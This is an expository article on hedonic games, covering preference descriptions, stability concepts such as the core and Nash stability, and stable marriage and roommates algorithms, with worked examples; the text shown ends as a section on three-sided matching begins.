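# Hedonic games: stable partitions of agents into groups of any size

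## What is a hedonic game?

A hedonic game is a model of how people or other decision-makers sort themselves into groups. Each participant ranks the groups it could belong to, and the outcome is a division of all participants into groups that do not overlap. "Hedonic" means that each participant cares only about who is in its own group. The model belongs to cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can do by acting together.

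*Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012), a survey of the field, lists households, sport clubs, research networks, political parties and trade unions as examples of such groups. *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) also includes robots and software among the possible participants, all of which game theorists call agents.

Hedonic games are related to the better-known problems of matching theory, such as pairing men with women or assigning students to colleges. Matching problems restrict which groups can form, for example to couples or to one college with its students, while a hedonic game allows any set of agents to form a group. Several of the best results in matching theory depend on this restriction, and much of the research on hedonic games studies which of these results still hold without it.

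### Agents, coalitions and partitions

A hedonic game consists of a finite set N of n agents and, for each agent i, a preference relation ≽ᵢ over the coalitions that contain i. A coalition is any non-empty subset of N, so a single agent on its own counts as one. S ≽ᵢ T means that i likes S at least as much as T. The relation must be complete, so that i can compare any two coalitions it might join, and transitive, so that if S ≽ᵢ T and T ≽ᵢ U, then S ≽ᵢ U. An agent may be indifferent between two different coalitions; if it never is, its preferences are strict.

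An outcome is a partition π of the agents into coalitions, and π(i) is the coalition that contains agent i. Agent i likes π at least as much as another partition π′ exactly when π(i) ≽ᵢ π′(i). This condition is the hedonic assumption that an agent's preferences over partitions depend only on its own coalition.

A small example, which recurs throughout the literature, has three people deciding who will share a flat with whom. Write 12 for the coalition of agents 1 and 2, and so on. Their rankings are:

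| Agent | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 123 |
| 2 | 23 | 12 | 2 | 123 |
| 3 | 13 | 23 | 3 | 123 |

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 are choosing flatmates. Each wants exactly one flatmate and would rather live alone than in a flat of three. Agent 1 prefers 2 as a flatmate, 2 prefers 3, and 3 prefers 1. There are five possible partitions: all three live together, all three live apart, or one of the three pairs shares while the remaining agent lives alone. Aziz and Savani point out that if agent 1 lives alone, it is indifferent to whether 2 and 3 share, because its own coalition is the same either way. None of the five partitions is core-stable, which means that in each of them some agents would all rather leave and form their own coalition.

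### No money and no neighbours

This definition does not include money. In many other models of cooperative game theory, a coalition earns a sum and its members bargain over how to split it, so a group can keep a member who might leave by paying them more. Here, flatmate 2 cannot persuade flatmate 1 to join a flat of three by offering to cover most of the rent, because the model has no rent. The model can account for payments only if a rule fixes them beforehand. For instance, if every law partnership divides its profits equally, a lawyer can work out their share in each possible partnership and rank the partnerships accordingly.

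Hedonic preferences also leave out how the other agents are grouped. Aziz and Savani write that they "completely ignore inter-coalitional dependencies". This assumption seems about right for people sharing flats, and it is probably close for athletes who train in separate squads. It fits less well where groups compete. An opposition party cares which of its rivals govern together, and a firm outside a cartel gains or loses by what the cartel does. Researchers have still used hedonic games to model coalition governments, so they have sometimes accepted the assumption as a simplification.

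The earliest version of the model included goods. In *Hedonic Coalitions*, Drèze and Greenberg (1980) made each person's utility depend on both the goods they consume and the coalition they belong to. They found that, except under quite restrictive assumptions, a society may need to transfer goods between coalitions to reach Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. They also proposed two concepts of "individual stability" to study when no individual has both the incentive and the opportunity to change coalition.

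About twenty years later, two groups of economists independently dropped the consumption bundle and kept only the coalition. *Core in a Simple Coalition Formation Game* (Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez, 1999; journal version 2001) focused on whether groups would break away together. *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) also formally defined stability against agents who move one at a time. Without goods, the question of transfers disappeared too, leaving only the question of who is with whom. Most later work uses this version.

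### Matching problems as hedonic games

The pure model lets any set of agents form a coalition, while a matching problem allows only some sets. Matching problems still fit the model because agents can rank the forbidden coalitions below being alone. For example, Woeginger describes people who refuse certain partners as ranking a couple with any of them below being alone. The same method excludes whole kinds of group.

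In the stable marriage problem, which Gale and Shapley introduced in 1962, the agents are men and women, and only couples of one man and one woman may form. To write this as a hedonic game, each man ranks the couples that contain him in the order in which he likes the women, followed by being alone, and then every other coalition. Each woman ranks her coalitions in the same way. A partition is individually rational if no agent likes its coalition less than being alone. The individually rational partitions of this game are the matchings, which contain only couples and single people. Nobody would leave a matching to join a forbidden group, because every member of such a group would rather be alone. A group would be ruled out even if only one of its members preferred being alone.

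The stable roommates problem has a single population instead of two sides, and any two people may share a room. Each agent can rank the pairs that contain it in any order, but ranks every group of three or more below being alone. The flatmates' preferences nearly fit this pattern, since each ranks the only group of three last.

College admissions can be written as a hedonic game whose agents are the colleges and the students. Each college has a quota, the largest number of students it can take. A permitted coalition is either a student alone or one college with any number of students from zero up to its quota. Colleges rank sets of students, and students care only about which college they attend. Suppose college c has two places and the students are s, t and u. Then s is indifferent between {c, s}, {c, s, t} and {c, s, u}, and prefers them to {s} if c is acceptable to s. Student s ranks {s,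 t} and {c, s, t, u} below {s} because neither is permitted.

Because of those ties, if college c replaces t with u, then c and u may both gain while s, who stays, gains nothing. If they do, the new class threatens the old arrangement when a breakaway group needs only some members to gain and none to lose, but not when it needs every member to gain. The ties reflect the original problem's assumption that students do not care about their classmates. In a hedonic game, a student can rank {c, s, t} above {c, s, u} without any change to the model.

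### The length of a ranking

A man in a marriage market with n women can state his preferences as a list of at most n names, but an agent in a general hedonic game with n agents has to rank 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, because each of the other n − 1 agents can be in its coalition or out of it. That is 4 coalitions per agent in a game with three agents, 512 with ten, and 536,870,912 with thirty. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (2025) gives this count as the reason compact descriptions matter. Woeginger calls the full listing "inefficient, wasteful and unwieldy".

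The length of the description also affects which problems count as hard, because computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length of its input. An algorithm is usually considered efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of that length, such as the square or the cube.

Suppose that every agent likes certain group sizes and hates all others. Does some partition give everybody a size they like? Anyone can check a proposed partition quickly by counting the agents in each group. The question is therefore in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. Darmann and colleagues proved in 2012 that it is also NP-complete, which means that a computer can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm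 for one NP-complete problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, whether or not it is in NP itself.

Running time is measured against the length of the input, so a needlessly long description can make a problem look easy. Woeginger gives the example of checking whether any coalition would break away from a given partition. If the input is the full listing, checking all of the roughly 2ⁿ coalitions takes polynomial time, because the input is already about that long. With a short description, the same search takes exponential time. Results about the difficulty of hedonic games therefore hold for a particular way of writing the preferences down, and researchers have proposed quite a few.

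### Short descriptions of preferences

Ballester suggested in 2004 that each agent shorten its ranking by listing only its individually rational coalitions, those it likes at least as much as being alone. The omitted coalitions cannot matter, because the agent would leave any of them. Flatmate 1's list is then 12, 13, 1. Roommates and marriage problems also have short lists. But an agent who prefers any company to being alone still has to list all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions that contain it.

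Other descriptions start from what an agent thinks of other agents singly. In an **additively separable** game, agent i gives every other agent j a number vᵢ(j), positive or negative, and values a coalition C by the sum:

uᵢ(C) = Σ vᵢ(j), over all j in C other than i.

Being alone has value 0. Describing the game takes n(n − 1) numbers, or 870 for thirty agents. The game is symmetric if vᵢ(j) = vⱼ(i) for every pair of agents i and j.

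Adding values in this way requires j to be worth the same to i in every coalition, so it cannot represent the flatmates' preferences. Flatmate 1 prefers both 12 and 13 to living alone, so v₁(2) and v₁(3) would both have to be positive. Their sum would then be positive too, so flatmate 1 would have to prefer the flat of three to living alone, which it does not.

**Fractional** hedonic games replace the sum with an average. Aziz, Brandl and colleagues (2018), in *Fractional Hedonic Games*, started the formal study of these games. The value of a coalition is the additive sum divided by the size of the coalition, where the agent counts itself as a member with value 0:

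uᵢ(C) = (Σ vᵢ(j)) / |C|.

In a fractional hedonic game, an agent's value for a group is the sum of its values for the members divided by the group's size. If friends are worth 1 and everyone else 0, a pair of friends gives each of them 1/2. Adding a third mutual friend raises this to 2/3, while adding a stranger lowers it to 1/3. An agent with four friends in a group of ten gets 4/10, less than the 1/2 it would get in a pair with one friend, although a plain sum would favour the larger group. *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* (2026) lists additively separable and fractional games among the most studied classes.

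In some hedonic games, each agent knows only which of the others are its friends and which are its enemies. An agent's friend may regard it as an enemy. Dimitrov, Borm, Hendrickx and Sung introduced two rules in 2006 for ranking coalitions in this case. Under **friend-oriented** preferences, an agent prefers the coalition with more friends and breaks ties by choosing the one with fewer enemies. Under **enemy-oriented** preferences, it prefers the coalition with fewer enemies and breaks ties by choosing the one with more friends.

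Both rules can be written as additive games. Elkind, Flammini and Varricchio (2025), in *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games*, encode the friend-oriented rule by giving each friend the value 1 and each enemy −1/n. An agent has at most n − 1 enemies, so all of them together cannot cancel one friend, and the agent will accept any number of enemies as long as at least one friend is there. For the enemy-oriented rule, a friend is worth 1 and an enemy −n. Even all of an agent's friends together cannot make up for one enemy, so the agent would rather be alone than share a coalition with any enemy.

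In an **anonymous** game, agents care only about the size of their coalition, so each needs to rank at most n sizes. Woeginger gives the example of a chess club whose members want an even number of people so that everybody has an opponent. Marriage is nearly the opposite, since all permitted couples have the same size and only the partner's identity matters.

Cechlárová and Romero-Medina proposed in 2001 that an agent might judge a coalition by a single member. With **best-member** preferences, the agent compares the most attractive companion in each coalition, and between two coalitions with equally attractive best companions it prefers the smaller. Without that tie-break everyone would be content in one group of all n agents, because everyone's favourite would be in it. With **worst-member** preferences the agent compares the least attractive companions, and size plays no part. Aziz, Harrenstein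 and Pyrga (2011), in *Individual-based stability in hedonic games depending on the best or worst players*, work out both rankings for an agent 1 who likes 2 best, then 3, then being alone, and would rather be alone than with 4:

- Best-member: 12, then 123 and 124 equally, then 1234, 13, 134, 1, 14.
- Worst-member: 12, then 123 and 13 equally, then 1, then every coalition with 4 in it.

The optimist accepts 4's company if 2 comes along, and ranks 124 above 13. Aziz and colleagues also consider a stricter best-member rule, in which one unacceptable companion makes the whole coalition unacceptable. The marriage problem is a special case under both this rule and the worst-member rule. In a couple, each partner has only one companion, who is both best and worst, and any larger group of men and women contains two people of the same sex, who find each other unacceptable.

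The choice of description matters even with three agents. An example from Elkind and colleagues concerns the coalition 123, where agent 1 regards 2 as a friend and 3 as an enemy. The table adds a fractional version, in which agent 1 values 3 at 0, and a worst-member version, in which agent 1 ranks 3 below being alone. In the table, ~ marks indifference.

| Description | Agent 1's view of 2 and 3 | Value of 123 to agent 1 | Agent 1's full ranking |
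|---|---|---|---|
| Friend-oriented | 1 and −1/3 | 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 | 12, 123, 1, 13 |
| Enemy-oriented | 1 and −3 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 12, 1, 123, 13 |
| Fractional | 1 and 0 | (1 + 0)/3 = 1/3 | 12, 123, 1 ~ 13 |
| Worst-member | 2 above being alone, 3 below | the same as 13 | 12, 1, 123 ~ 13 |

Agent 1 likes the pair {1, 2} best in every row. With friend-oriented or fractional preferences, agent 1 stays when agent 3 joins, but with the other two types it would rather be alone.

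**Hedonic coalition nets**, which Elkind and Wooldridge introduced in 2009, can express the flatmates' preferences, unlike the families built from opinions about single agents or from sizes. Each agent has a set of rules, each pairing a logical condition on the coalition with a number. The agent values a coalition by adding up the numbers of all the rules whose conditions hold. Three rules are enough for flatmate 1: "2 is in and 3 is out" is worth 2, "3 is in and 2 is out" is worth 1, and "2 and 3 are both in" is worth −1. This gives 12 the value 2, 13 the value 1, living alone 0, and the flat of three −1, which is the right order. An additively separable game is the special case where each agent has one rule, "j is in", for each other agent j.

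Coalition nets can describe every hedonic game. Suksompong (2018), in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, shows that what he calls subset-additive games can do so too. In these games, an agent assigns numbers to sets of agents as well as to individuals, and adds up the numbers for all the sets its coalition contains. For example, flatmate 1 could assign 2 to agent 2, 1 to agent 3, and a further −4 to the two together. With either method, a ranking with little pattern still needs a description that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

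## When is a partition stable?

A partition is stable if no agents who want to change it are able to. There are several definitions of stability because situations differ in who can move and whose permission they need. For example, two people in different flats might be able to rent a new place together, or each might have to look for a spare room alone. The people already living in a flat with a spare room might be able to reject an applicant, and a lease might let the applicant's current flatmates stop them from leaving.

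### Group moves and single moves

A coalition S **blocks** a partition π if every agent i in S strictly prefers S to its current coalition, that is, S ≻ᵢ π(i). The members of S may come from several coalitions of π and can leave without anyone's permission. A partition is **core-stable** if no coalition blocks it, and the core is the set of core-stable partitions. S may also be a single agent, so every core-stable partition is individually rational.

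A coalition S **weakly blocks** π if forming S would make at least one member better off and none worse off, meaning that S ≽ᵢ π(i) for every i in S and S ≻ⱼ π(j) for at least one j in S. The **strict core** is the set of partitions that no coalition weakly blocks.

In the remaining definitions, one agent moves while the others stay where they are. Agent i may join a coalition T in π or form a group alone, in which case T is empty.

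- π is **Nash-stable** if no agent i has a T for which T ∪ {i} ≻ᵢ π(i).
- π is **individually stable** if no agent has such a move that the members of T would accept. They accept i if T ∪ {i} ≽ⱼ T for every j in T, so a member who is indifferent does not object.
- π is **contractually individually stable** if no agent has such a move that both the members of T and the agents it leaves behind would accept. Those left behind accept if π(i) \ {i} ≽ⱼ π(i) for each of them.

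In the last combination, an agent needs permission to leave a group but not to join one. Sung and Dimitrov (2005) called this contractual Nash stability in *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games*. Their example is a criminal society, where it is easier to join a gang than to get permission to leave one.

| Notion | Who moves | Condition on the move |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Any set of agents, into a coalition of their own | Every mover gains |
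| Strict core | Any set of agents, into a coalition of their own | At least one mover gains and none loses |
| Nash stability | One agent, into an existing coalition or into being alone | The mover gains |
| Individual stability | As for Nash stability | The mover gains and the coalition it joins agrees |
| Contractual Nash stability | As for Nash stability | The mover gains and the coalition it leaves agrees |
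| Contractual individual stability | As for Nash stability | The mover gains and both coalitions agree |

In the last three rows, one objection is enough to stop a move. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (2025) treats this as an extreme case. It sets one quota for the consent of the coalition an agent leaves and another for the coalition it joins. A quota of 0 means the agent needs no one's consent, and a quota of 1 means it needs everyone's. The four single-agent notions are therefore the four ways of setting each quota to 0 or 1.

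### The flatmates' five partitions

Each flatmate wants exactly one companion, and 1 would most like to live with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1. In the partition {12, 3}, flatmates 1 and 2 share a flat and 3 lives alone.

| Partition | A coalition that blocks it | A single move that the new flat accepts | Does anyone left behind object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {123} | 12 | 1 leaves to live alone | No, 2 and 3 prefer having the flat to themselves |
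| {1, 2, 3} | 12 | 1 moves in with 2 | No, 1 leaves nobody behind |
| {12, 3} | 23 | 2 moves in with 3 | Yes, 1 would be alone |
| {23, 1} | 13 | 3 moves in with 1 | Yes, 2 would be alone |
| {13, 2} | 12 | 1 moves in with 2 | Yes, 3 would be alone |

Every partition in this example has a blocking coalition, so the core is empty. In every partition, some agent also wants to move to another flat whose members would accept them, so no partition is individually stable or Nash-stable.

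The three partitions with a pair are contractually individually stable. In {12, 3}, agent 1 already has its favourite flatmate and agent 3 does not want to join a flat of three, so the only move anyone wants is agent 2's move to agent 3, which agent 1 would veto. The same reasoning covers {23, 1} and {13, 2}, so contractual individual stability does not help choose among the three.

### An undesired guest

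Another three-agent game, known as "an undesired guest", distinguishes the core from Nash stability. Agents 1 and 2 like each other and prefer not to be grouped with agent 3, while agent 3 prefers any company to being alone.

| Agent | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 123 | 13 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 123 | 23 |
| 3 | 123 | 23 | 13 | 3 |

In the partition {12, 3}, agents 1 and 2 have their favourite coalition, so neither would join a blocking coalition, and agent 3 cannot do better without them. The partition is therefore in the core, and even in the strict core. It is also individually stable, because 1 and 2 would turn agent 3 away. But it is not Nash-stable, because under that definition agent 3 could join them without their consent.

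No other partition of this game is Nash-stable either. If all three agents are alone, 1 or 2 will join the other. If agent 3 has company, its companions want to leave. Whether agent 3's wish to join 1 and 2 counts against the partition {12, 3} depends on the setting. For example, an uninvited person can sit down at a table in a public park, but can't move into somebody's flat.

### Which notions imply which

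Requiring a mover to get permission can only rule out moves, so a partition that is stable without the requirement is also stable with it. Nash stability therefore implies individual stability, which implies contractual individual stability. Nash stability also implies contractual Nash stability, which in turn implies contractual individual stability. The strict core is contained in the core because any coalition that blocks a partition also weakly blocks it.

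Every partition in the strict core is also individually stable. Suppose agent i wants to join T and the members of T accept. Then i gains from T ∪ {i} and nobody in T loses, so T ∪ {i} weakly blocks the partition. If T is empty, agent i blocks it alone.

A core-stable partition need not be individually stable when agents can be indifferent. Suppose agent 1 prefers living with agent 2 to living alone, and agent 2 is indifferent between the two. The partition {{1}, {2}} is core-stable because agent 2 would not gain from forming the pair. It is not individually stable, because agent 1 would gain by joining agent 2, who would be no worse off.

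If all preferences are strict, the core and the strict core coincide. Suppose that S weakly blocks π. S cannot be in π, because then none of its members would gain. So each member's coalition in π differs from S, and because preferences are strict, each member strictly prefers S to it. S therefore blocks π.

Nash stability and the core do not imply each other. The undesired guest example shows that a core-stable partition may not be Nash-stable. For the other direction, suppose three musicians prefer playing as a trio to playing alone, and playing alone to playing in a duo. If all three play alone, nobody wants to join one of the others, so the partition is Nash-stable. It is not core-stable, because all three would gain by moving together into a trio.

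### Pareto optimality

A partition π is **Pareto optimal** if no other partition is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. This condition tests efficiency and ignores whether the agents could organise the change themselves, but it implies contractual individual stability. If a partition is not contractually individually stable, some agent can make a move that benefits it and harms nobody in the coalition it leaves or the one it joins. Agents in other coalitions are unaffected, because hedonic agents care only about their own coalition. The move therefore makes someone better off and nobody worse off, so the original partition is not Pareto optimal.

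Every hedonic game has a Pareto-optimal partition. Repeatedly switching to a partition that is better for someone and worse for nobody must end at one, because no partition can come up twice and there are only finitely many. Pareto-optimal partitions are contractually individually stable, so every hedonic game has a contractually individually stable partition. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) points out that the other three single-agent notions do not guarantee that a stable partition exists.

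Sung and Dimitrov proved the slightly stronger result that there is always a partition from which no set of agents can break away so that some of them gain and no agent, inside or outside the set, loses. Their procedure starts with all agents in one coalition and carries out such breakaways until none is possible. Each agent can belong to 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, so it can improve its position at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 times, and there are at most n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) steps. This bound is 9 for the flatmates, but one step is enough. If 1 and 2 leave the flat of three, all three agents gain, and any further change would make agent 1 worse off.

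Even with this guarantee, an agent may be stuck in a coalition it dislikes. In an example from the same paper, agent 1 ranks its coalitions 12, 1, 123, 13 from best to worst, while agents 2 and 3 both like the group of three best. The partition {123} is contractually individually stable even though agent 1 would rather be alone. Agent 3 would be worse off if agent 1 left, so it blocks the move. Starting the improvements with every agent alone avoids such cases, because no step harms anyone and so no agent ends up worse off than it would be alone.

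A contractually individually stable partition need not be Pareto optimal. When the three musicians each play alone, none of them can do better by moving on their own, yet all of them would prefer the trio. Every partition in the strict core is Pareto optimal, because if another partition were better for agent i and worse for nobody, i's coalition in that partition would weakly block the current one.

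### Stable matchings as stable partitions

In the marriage and roommates problems, a matching is stable if nobody would rather be alone than with their partner, and no two people prefer each other to what they have now. These conditions exclude blocking coalitions of one and two agents, while core stability excludes blocking coalitions of every size. The stable matchings are still exactly the core-stable partitions, because everyone ranks groups of three or more below being alone, so each member of a larger blocking coalition would also block the partition alone.

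In college admissions, the strict core is closer than the core to the usual definition of stability. Matching theory calls an assignment unstable if a college and a new student would both gain from the student taking the place of one of the college's current students. The students who stay are indifferent to the change, so the new class only weakly blocks the assignment.

Stability notions based on single moves are less familiar in matching theory. Aziz (2013), in *Stable Marriage and Roommate Problems with Individual-based Stability*, argues that they suit situations in which people trust each other little, cannot easily coordinate, or can approach only those who are unattached. Since nobody wants to be in a group of three, an agent in a matching problem can only move to being alone or join someone who is single. Two married people who prefer each other to their spouses make a matching unstable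 in the usual sense, but neither can form the new pair with a single move.

Nash stability is very undemanding in some markets. If there are as many men as women and each finds everyone of the opposite sex acceptable, any matching that leaves nobody single is Nash-stable, even if each person is with their least favourite partner.

In other markets, no matching is Nash-stable. Suppose there is one man and one woman, and he wants to marry her but she would rather be alone. If they are single, he joins her, and if they are together, she leaves. The matching in which both are single is individually stable, however, because she can refuse him. Aziz proved that every marriage problem has an individually stable matching, even if people are indifferent between some options.

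The proof changes the preferences so that anyone who is indifferent between a partner and being alone now prefers the partner. Gale and Shapley's algorithm for the marriage problem then finds a stable matching for the new preferences. Suppose a man wanted to leave this matching for a single woman who would accept him. Under the new preferences she would strictly prefer him to being alone, so the two would block the matching, contradicting its stability.

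Deciding whether a marriage problem has a Nash-stable matching, however, is NP-complete. Aziz proves this by turning a known NP-complete graph problem into a marriage problem. The graph's vertices form two sets, A and B, with n vertices each, and edges run only between the sets. The problem is to decide whether one can pick at most k edges so that no two share a vertex and every other edge shares a vertex with a picked one. Aziz makes the vertices into people who want to marry their neighbours in the graph. He adds one recluse, who wants to be alone, and n − k seekers, who would marry the recluse or anyone in A. People in A accept a seeker but prefer any neighbour in B.

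An unmarried seeker would move in with the recluse, who would then leave. A Nash-stable matching must therefore give every seeker a spouse from A, which leaves at most k people in A to marry their neighbours in B. Nobody else in A can have an unmarried neighbour in B, because they would move to that neighbour. The marriages between A and B therefore form a set of at most k disjoint edges to which no other can be added. Conversely, any such set gives a Nash-stable matching, so an efficient test for whether a Nash-stable matching exists would also solve the graph problem.

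A roommates problem may have no individually stable matching. In the flatmates game, for example, the three agents keep leaving one another in a circle. Aziz uses copies of this game to prove that deciding whether a roommates problem has an individually stable matching is also NP-complete.

| Notion | Marriage | Roommates |
|---|---|---|
| Nash stability | May not exist; NP-complete to decide | May not exist; NP-complete to decide |
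| Individual stability | Always exists | May not exist; NP-complete to decide |
| Contractual Nash stability | Always exists | Always exists |
| Contractual individual stability | Always exists | Always exists |

For every case in this table where a stable matching always exists, an algorithm finds one in a number of steps proportional to n². Both hardness proofs use people who are indifferent between partners, and Aziz did not settle whether the problems stay hard without such ties.

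Under individual stability a move needs the new partner's consent, and under contractual Nash stability it needs the old partner's. The two notions behave differently because only under the first can a person lose a partner without agreeing to it. Suppose that everyone starts alone and moves whenever they want to and their current partner agrees. Anyone who moves in with a single person is better off, and will refuse to let the new partner leave. Movers therefore never end up worse off, and the moves eventually stop. The person they moved in with may be unhappy. In the example of the man and the woman who wants to be alone, the only contractually Nash-stable matching is the one in which she cannot leave.

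Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *Unilateral stability in matching problems*, study pairings of an even number of people. They assume that a pairing is unstable if anyone would approach a member of another pair, even if that person is not interested. If everyone may approach everyone else, a pairing is stable only if each person is paired with their first choice, which is very rare.

They therefore add a social norm that permits some couples and forbids the rest. Each person must be paired with their favourite among the partners the norm permits, and no pairing could meet this condition with a larger set of permitted couples. The pairings that satisfy both requirements are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. To support a given pairing, the norm has to forbid every couple in which at least one person would prefer the other to their current partner. If another pairing is better for some people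 and worse for nobody, supporting it requires forbidding fewer couples, so the original norm was not as permissive as possible.

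## Why do stable pairs always exist in two-sided matching, but not stable roommates or triples?

Every marriage problem has a stable matching, and therefore a core-stable partition. Gale and Shapley proved this in 1962 with an algorithm in which men propose and women answer. Their proof depends on having two sides and groups of two, and if either condition fails, there may be no stable outcome.

### The Gale–Shapley algorithm

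In each round, every man without a partner proposes to his favourite among the women who have not yet rejected him. Each woman keeps the best man who has proposed to her so far and rejects the rest. She can still drop the man she is keeping if a better one proposes later. Suppose three men A, B and C and three women X, Y and Z have these rankings, from best to worst:

| Man | Ranking | Woman | Ranking |
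|---|---|---|---|
| A | X, Y, Z | X | B, C, A |
| B | Y, Z, X | Y | A, B, C |
| C | X, Z, Y | Z | C, B, A |

1. A and C propose to X, and B proposes to Y. X keeps C and rejects A.
2. A proposes to Y, who prefers him to B and drops B.
3. B proposes to Z, who has no other offer and keeps him.

The result is AY, BZ, CX. The algorithm stops because no man proposes to the same woman twice, so n men and n women can produce at most n² proposals. Here the limit is nine, and the algorithm needed five. Nobody ends up single if everyone is acceptable to the other side. Once a woman receives a proposal, she always has a partner, so if all n women had rejected the same man, they would all have partners among the other n − 1 men, which is impossible.

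To see that the result is stable, suppose a man prefers some woman to his wife. He must have proposed to her earlier, and she rejected him for someone she liked better. Women only switch to partners they prefer, so she prefers her husband to him, and the two do not block. In the example, A would rather be with X, but X prefers C.

According to *On constrained matchings, stable under random preferences* (2024), when men propose, the algorithm gives each man the best wife he can have in any stable matching. If the women propose instead, all three get their first choice at once, giving BX, AY, CZ. This matching is also stable, although B is now with the woman he likes least.

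Starting from an arbitrary matching and repairing blocking pairs as they appear does not always lead to a stable matching. Woeginger describes an example by Tamura with four men and four women, in which each blocking couple gets together and their former partners marry each other. Five of the 24 possible matchings are stable, but from 16 of the others the repairs cycle forever.

The stability proof relies on having two sides when it assumes that a woman's position only improves, because women only answer proposals while men only move down their lists. In a single population, everybody both makes and answers proposals. Person A can then hold B's proposal while C holds A's, in which case the proposals do not form pairs.

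The proof can treat a rejection as final because groups have only two members. X and A can form only one coalition together, so X has to judge A only once. In groups of three, X might reject A if the third member is B but accept him if it is C. A proposal would also need two acceptances, so X could leave a group for a new one that fails because the third member declines.

### Roommates with no stable matching

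Woeginger's example of an unstable roommates problem is a flatmates game with four agents, in which the other three all rank agent 4 last. Agent 1 ranks the others 2, 3, 4; agent 2 ranks them 3, 1, 4; agent 3 ranks them 1, 2, 4; and agent 4 ranks them 1, 2, 3. Everyone has to share with somebody, so three matchings are possible.

| Matching | Blocking pair | Why both gain |
|---|---|---|
| {12, 34} | 23 | 2 prefers 3 to 1, and 3 prefers 2 to 4 |
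| {13, 24} | 12 | 1 prefers 2 to 3, and 2 prefers 1 to 4 |
| {23, 14} | 13 | 3 prefers 1 to 2, and 1 prefers 3 to 4 |

Whoever has to share with agent 4 is the first choice of one of the other two, who would leave their current roommate for that agent.

In 1985 Irving published the efficient algorithm Knuth had asked for, which finds a stable matching of roommates when there is one. *The Stable Marriage Problem* (2021) outlines its two phases. In the first phase, everyone proposes to others in order of preference and keeps the best proposal they receive. When y keeps a proposal from x, the algorithm deletes every pair of y with someone y likes less than x, because no stable matching can contain such a pair. In the example, 1 proposes to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and each keeps the proposal they receive. Agent 4 then proposes to 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and each refuses. When everyone has rejected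 the same person, as here, there is no stable matching and the algorithm stops.

The second phase is for cases where nobody runs out of options but some lists still contain several names. Suppose the first and second choices go around a circle of four:

| Agent | Original ranking | List after the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 3 | 2, 4 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 4 | 3, 1 |
| 3 | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3 |

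Each agent has proposed to the next one in the circle and holds the proposal of the previous one. If 2 rejected 1, 1 would propose to 4, who would reject 3, who would propose to 2. This closed chain of rejections is called a rotation. The algorithm makes all these rejections at once, deleting the pairs 12 and 34. Every list then has one name left, and the matching {14, 23} is stable because 2 and 4 have their first choices.

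Irving proved that if a stable matching exists before such a step, one still exists after it, so if a list becomes empty, there was never a stable matching. This happens with the original three flatmates, whose only rotation contains all three pairs. The procedure takes a number of steps proportional to n², as Gale and Shapley's does.

### Odd cycles

A circle of four can be split into neighbouring pairs in two ways, {12, 34} and {14, 23}, and both are stable in the example. A circle of three cannot be split into pairs. Tan proved in 1991 that only cycles of odd length can prevent a stable matching of roommates with strict preferences.

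Tan arranges all the agents in cycles, so that everyone has a successor and a predecessor. A cycle of one is a person alone, and a cycle of two is a pair. The arrangement has to meet two conditions:

- In a cycle of three or more, everyone prefers their successor to their predecessor.
- No two people prefer each other to their predecessors.

Tan called this a "stable partition", but it is not a partition into coalitions as in hedonic games, because the members of a longer cycle do not form a group. According to *Perspectives on Unsolvability in the Roommates Problem* (2025), every roommates problem has at least one such arrangement, a stable matching exists exactly when the arrangement has no odd cycle of length three or more, and even cycles longer than two can always be broken into pairs. *Structural and Algorithmic Results for Stable Cycles and Partitions* (2024) adds that every arrangement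 for the same problem has the same odd cycles, with the same people in the same order.

For the four roommates, the arrangement is the cycle from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, with 4 alone. Anyone can check its two conditions, so it is also a short proof that no stable matching exists. In a marriage problem, every cycle of two or more people alternates between men and women, so its length is even. The theorem therefore gives another proof that stable marriages always exist.

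Odd cycles are common when many people have random preferences. Gusfield and Irving predicted in 1989 that a large random roommates problem almost never has a stable matching, and mathematicians have since proved it. For large n, their upper bound on the probability that n people have a stable matching is n^(−1/17), which falls so slowly that it is still 0.44 at n = 1,000,000.

The instability can also fall heavily on one person. *A Minimax Perspective on Almost-Stable Matchings* (2026) gives, for every whole number k, a roommates problem with 3ᵏ agents in which every matching leaves someone in at least k blocking pairs. With 27 agents, for example, someone always has at least three people with whom they could pair so that both would be better off.

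### Ties

In a marriage problem, a stable matching exists even when people are indifferent between some partners. Breaking the ties in any way and running the Gale–Shapley algorithm produces one, because any two people who both strictly preferred each other to their partners in the original rankings would still do so after the ties were broken.

In the roommates problem, how ties are broken can determine whether a stable matching exists. Suppose agent 3 in the four-person example is indifferent between 1 and 2. Breaking the tie in favour of 1 gives the original example, which has no stable matching. Breaking it in favour of 2 makes agents 2 and 3 each other's first choice, so {23, 14} is stable. A roommates problem with ties has a stable matching exactly when at least one way of breaking the ties gives a problem that has one. Forty two-way ties can be broken in 2⁴⁰ ways, about a trillion,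 so trying them all is impractical. Ronn proved that deciding whether a stable matching exists is NP-complete when ties are allowed.

### Families of three

Knuth suggested in 1976 that matching theory be extended to three kinds of agent, usually called men, women and dogs. A matching divides everyone into families of one man, one woman and one dog, and it is stable if no family blocks it. The market has sides, like the marriage problem, but its groups have three members.

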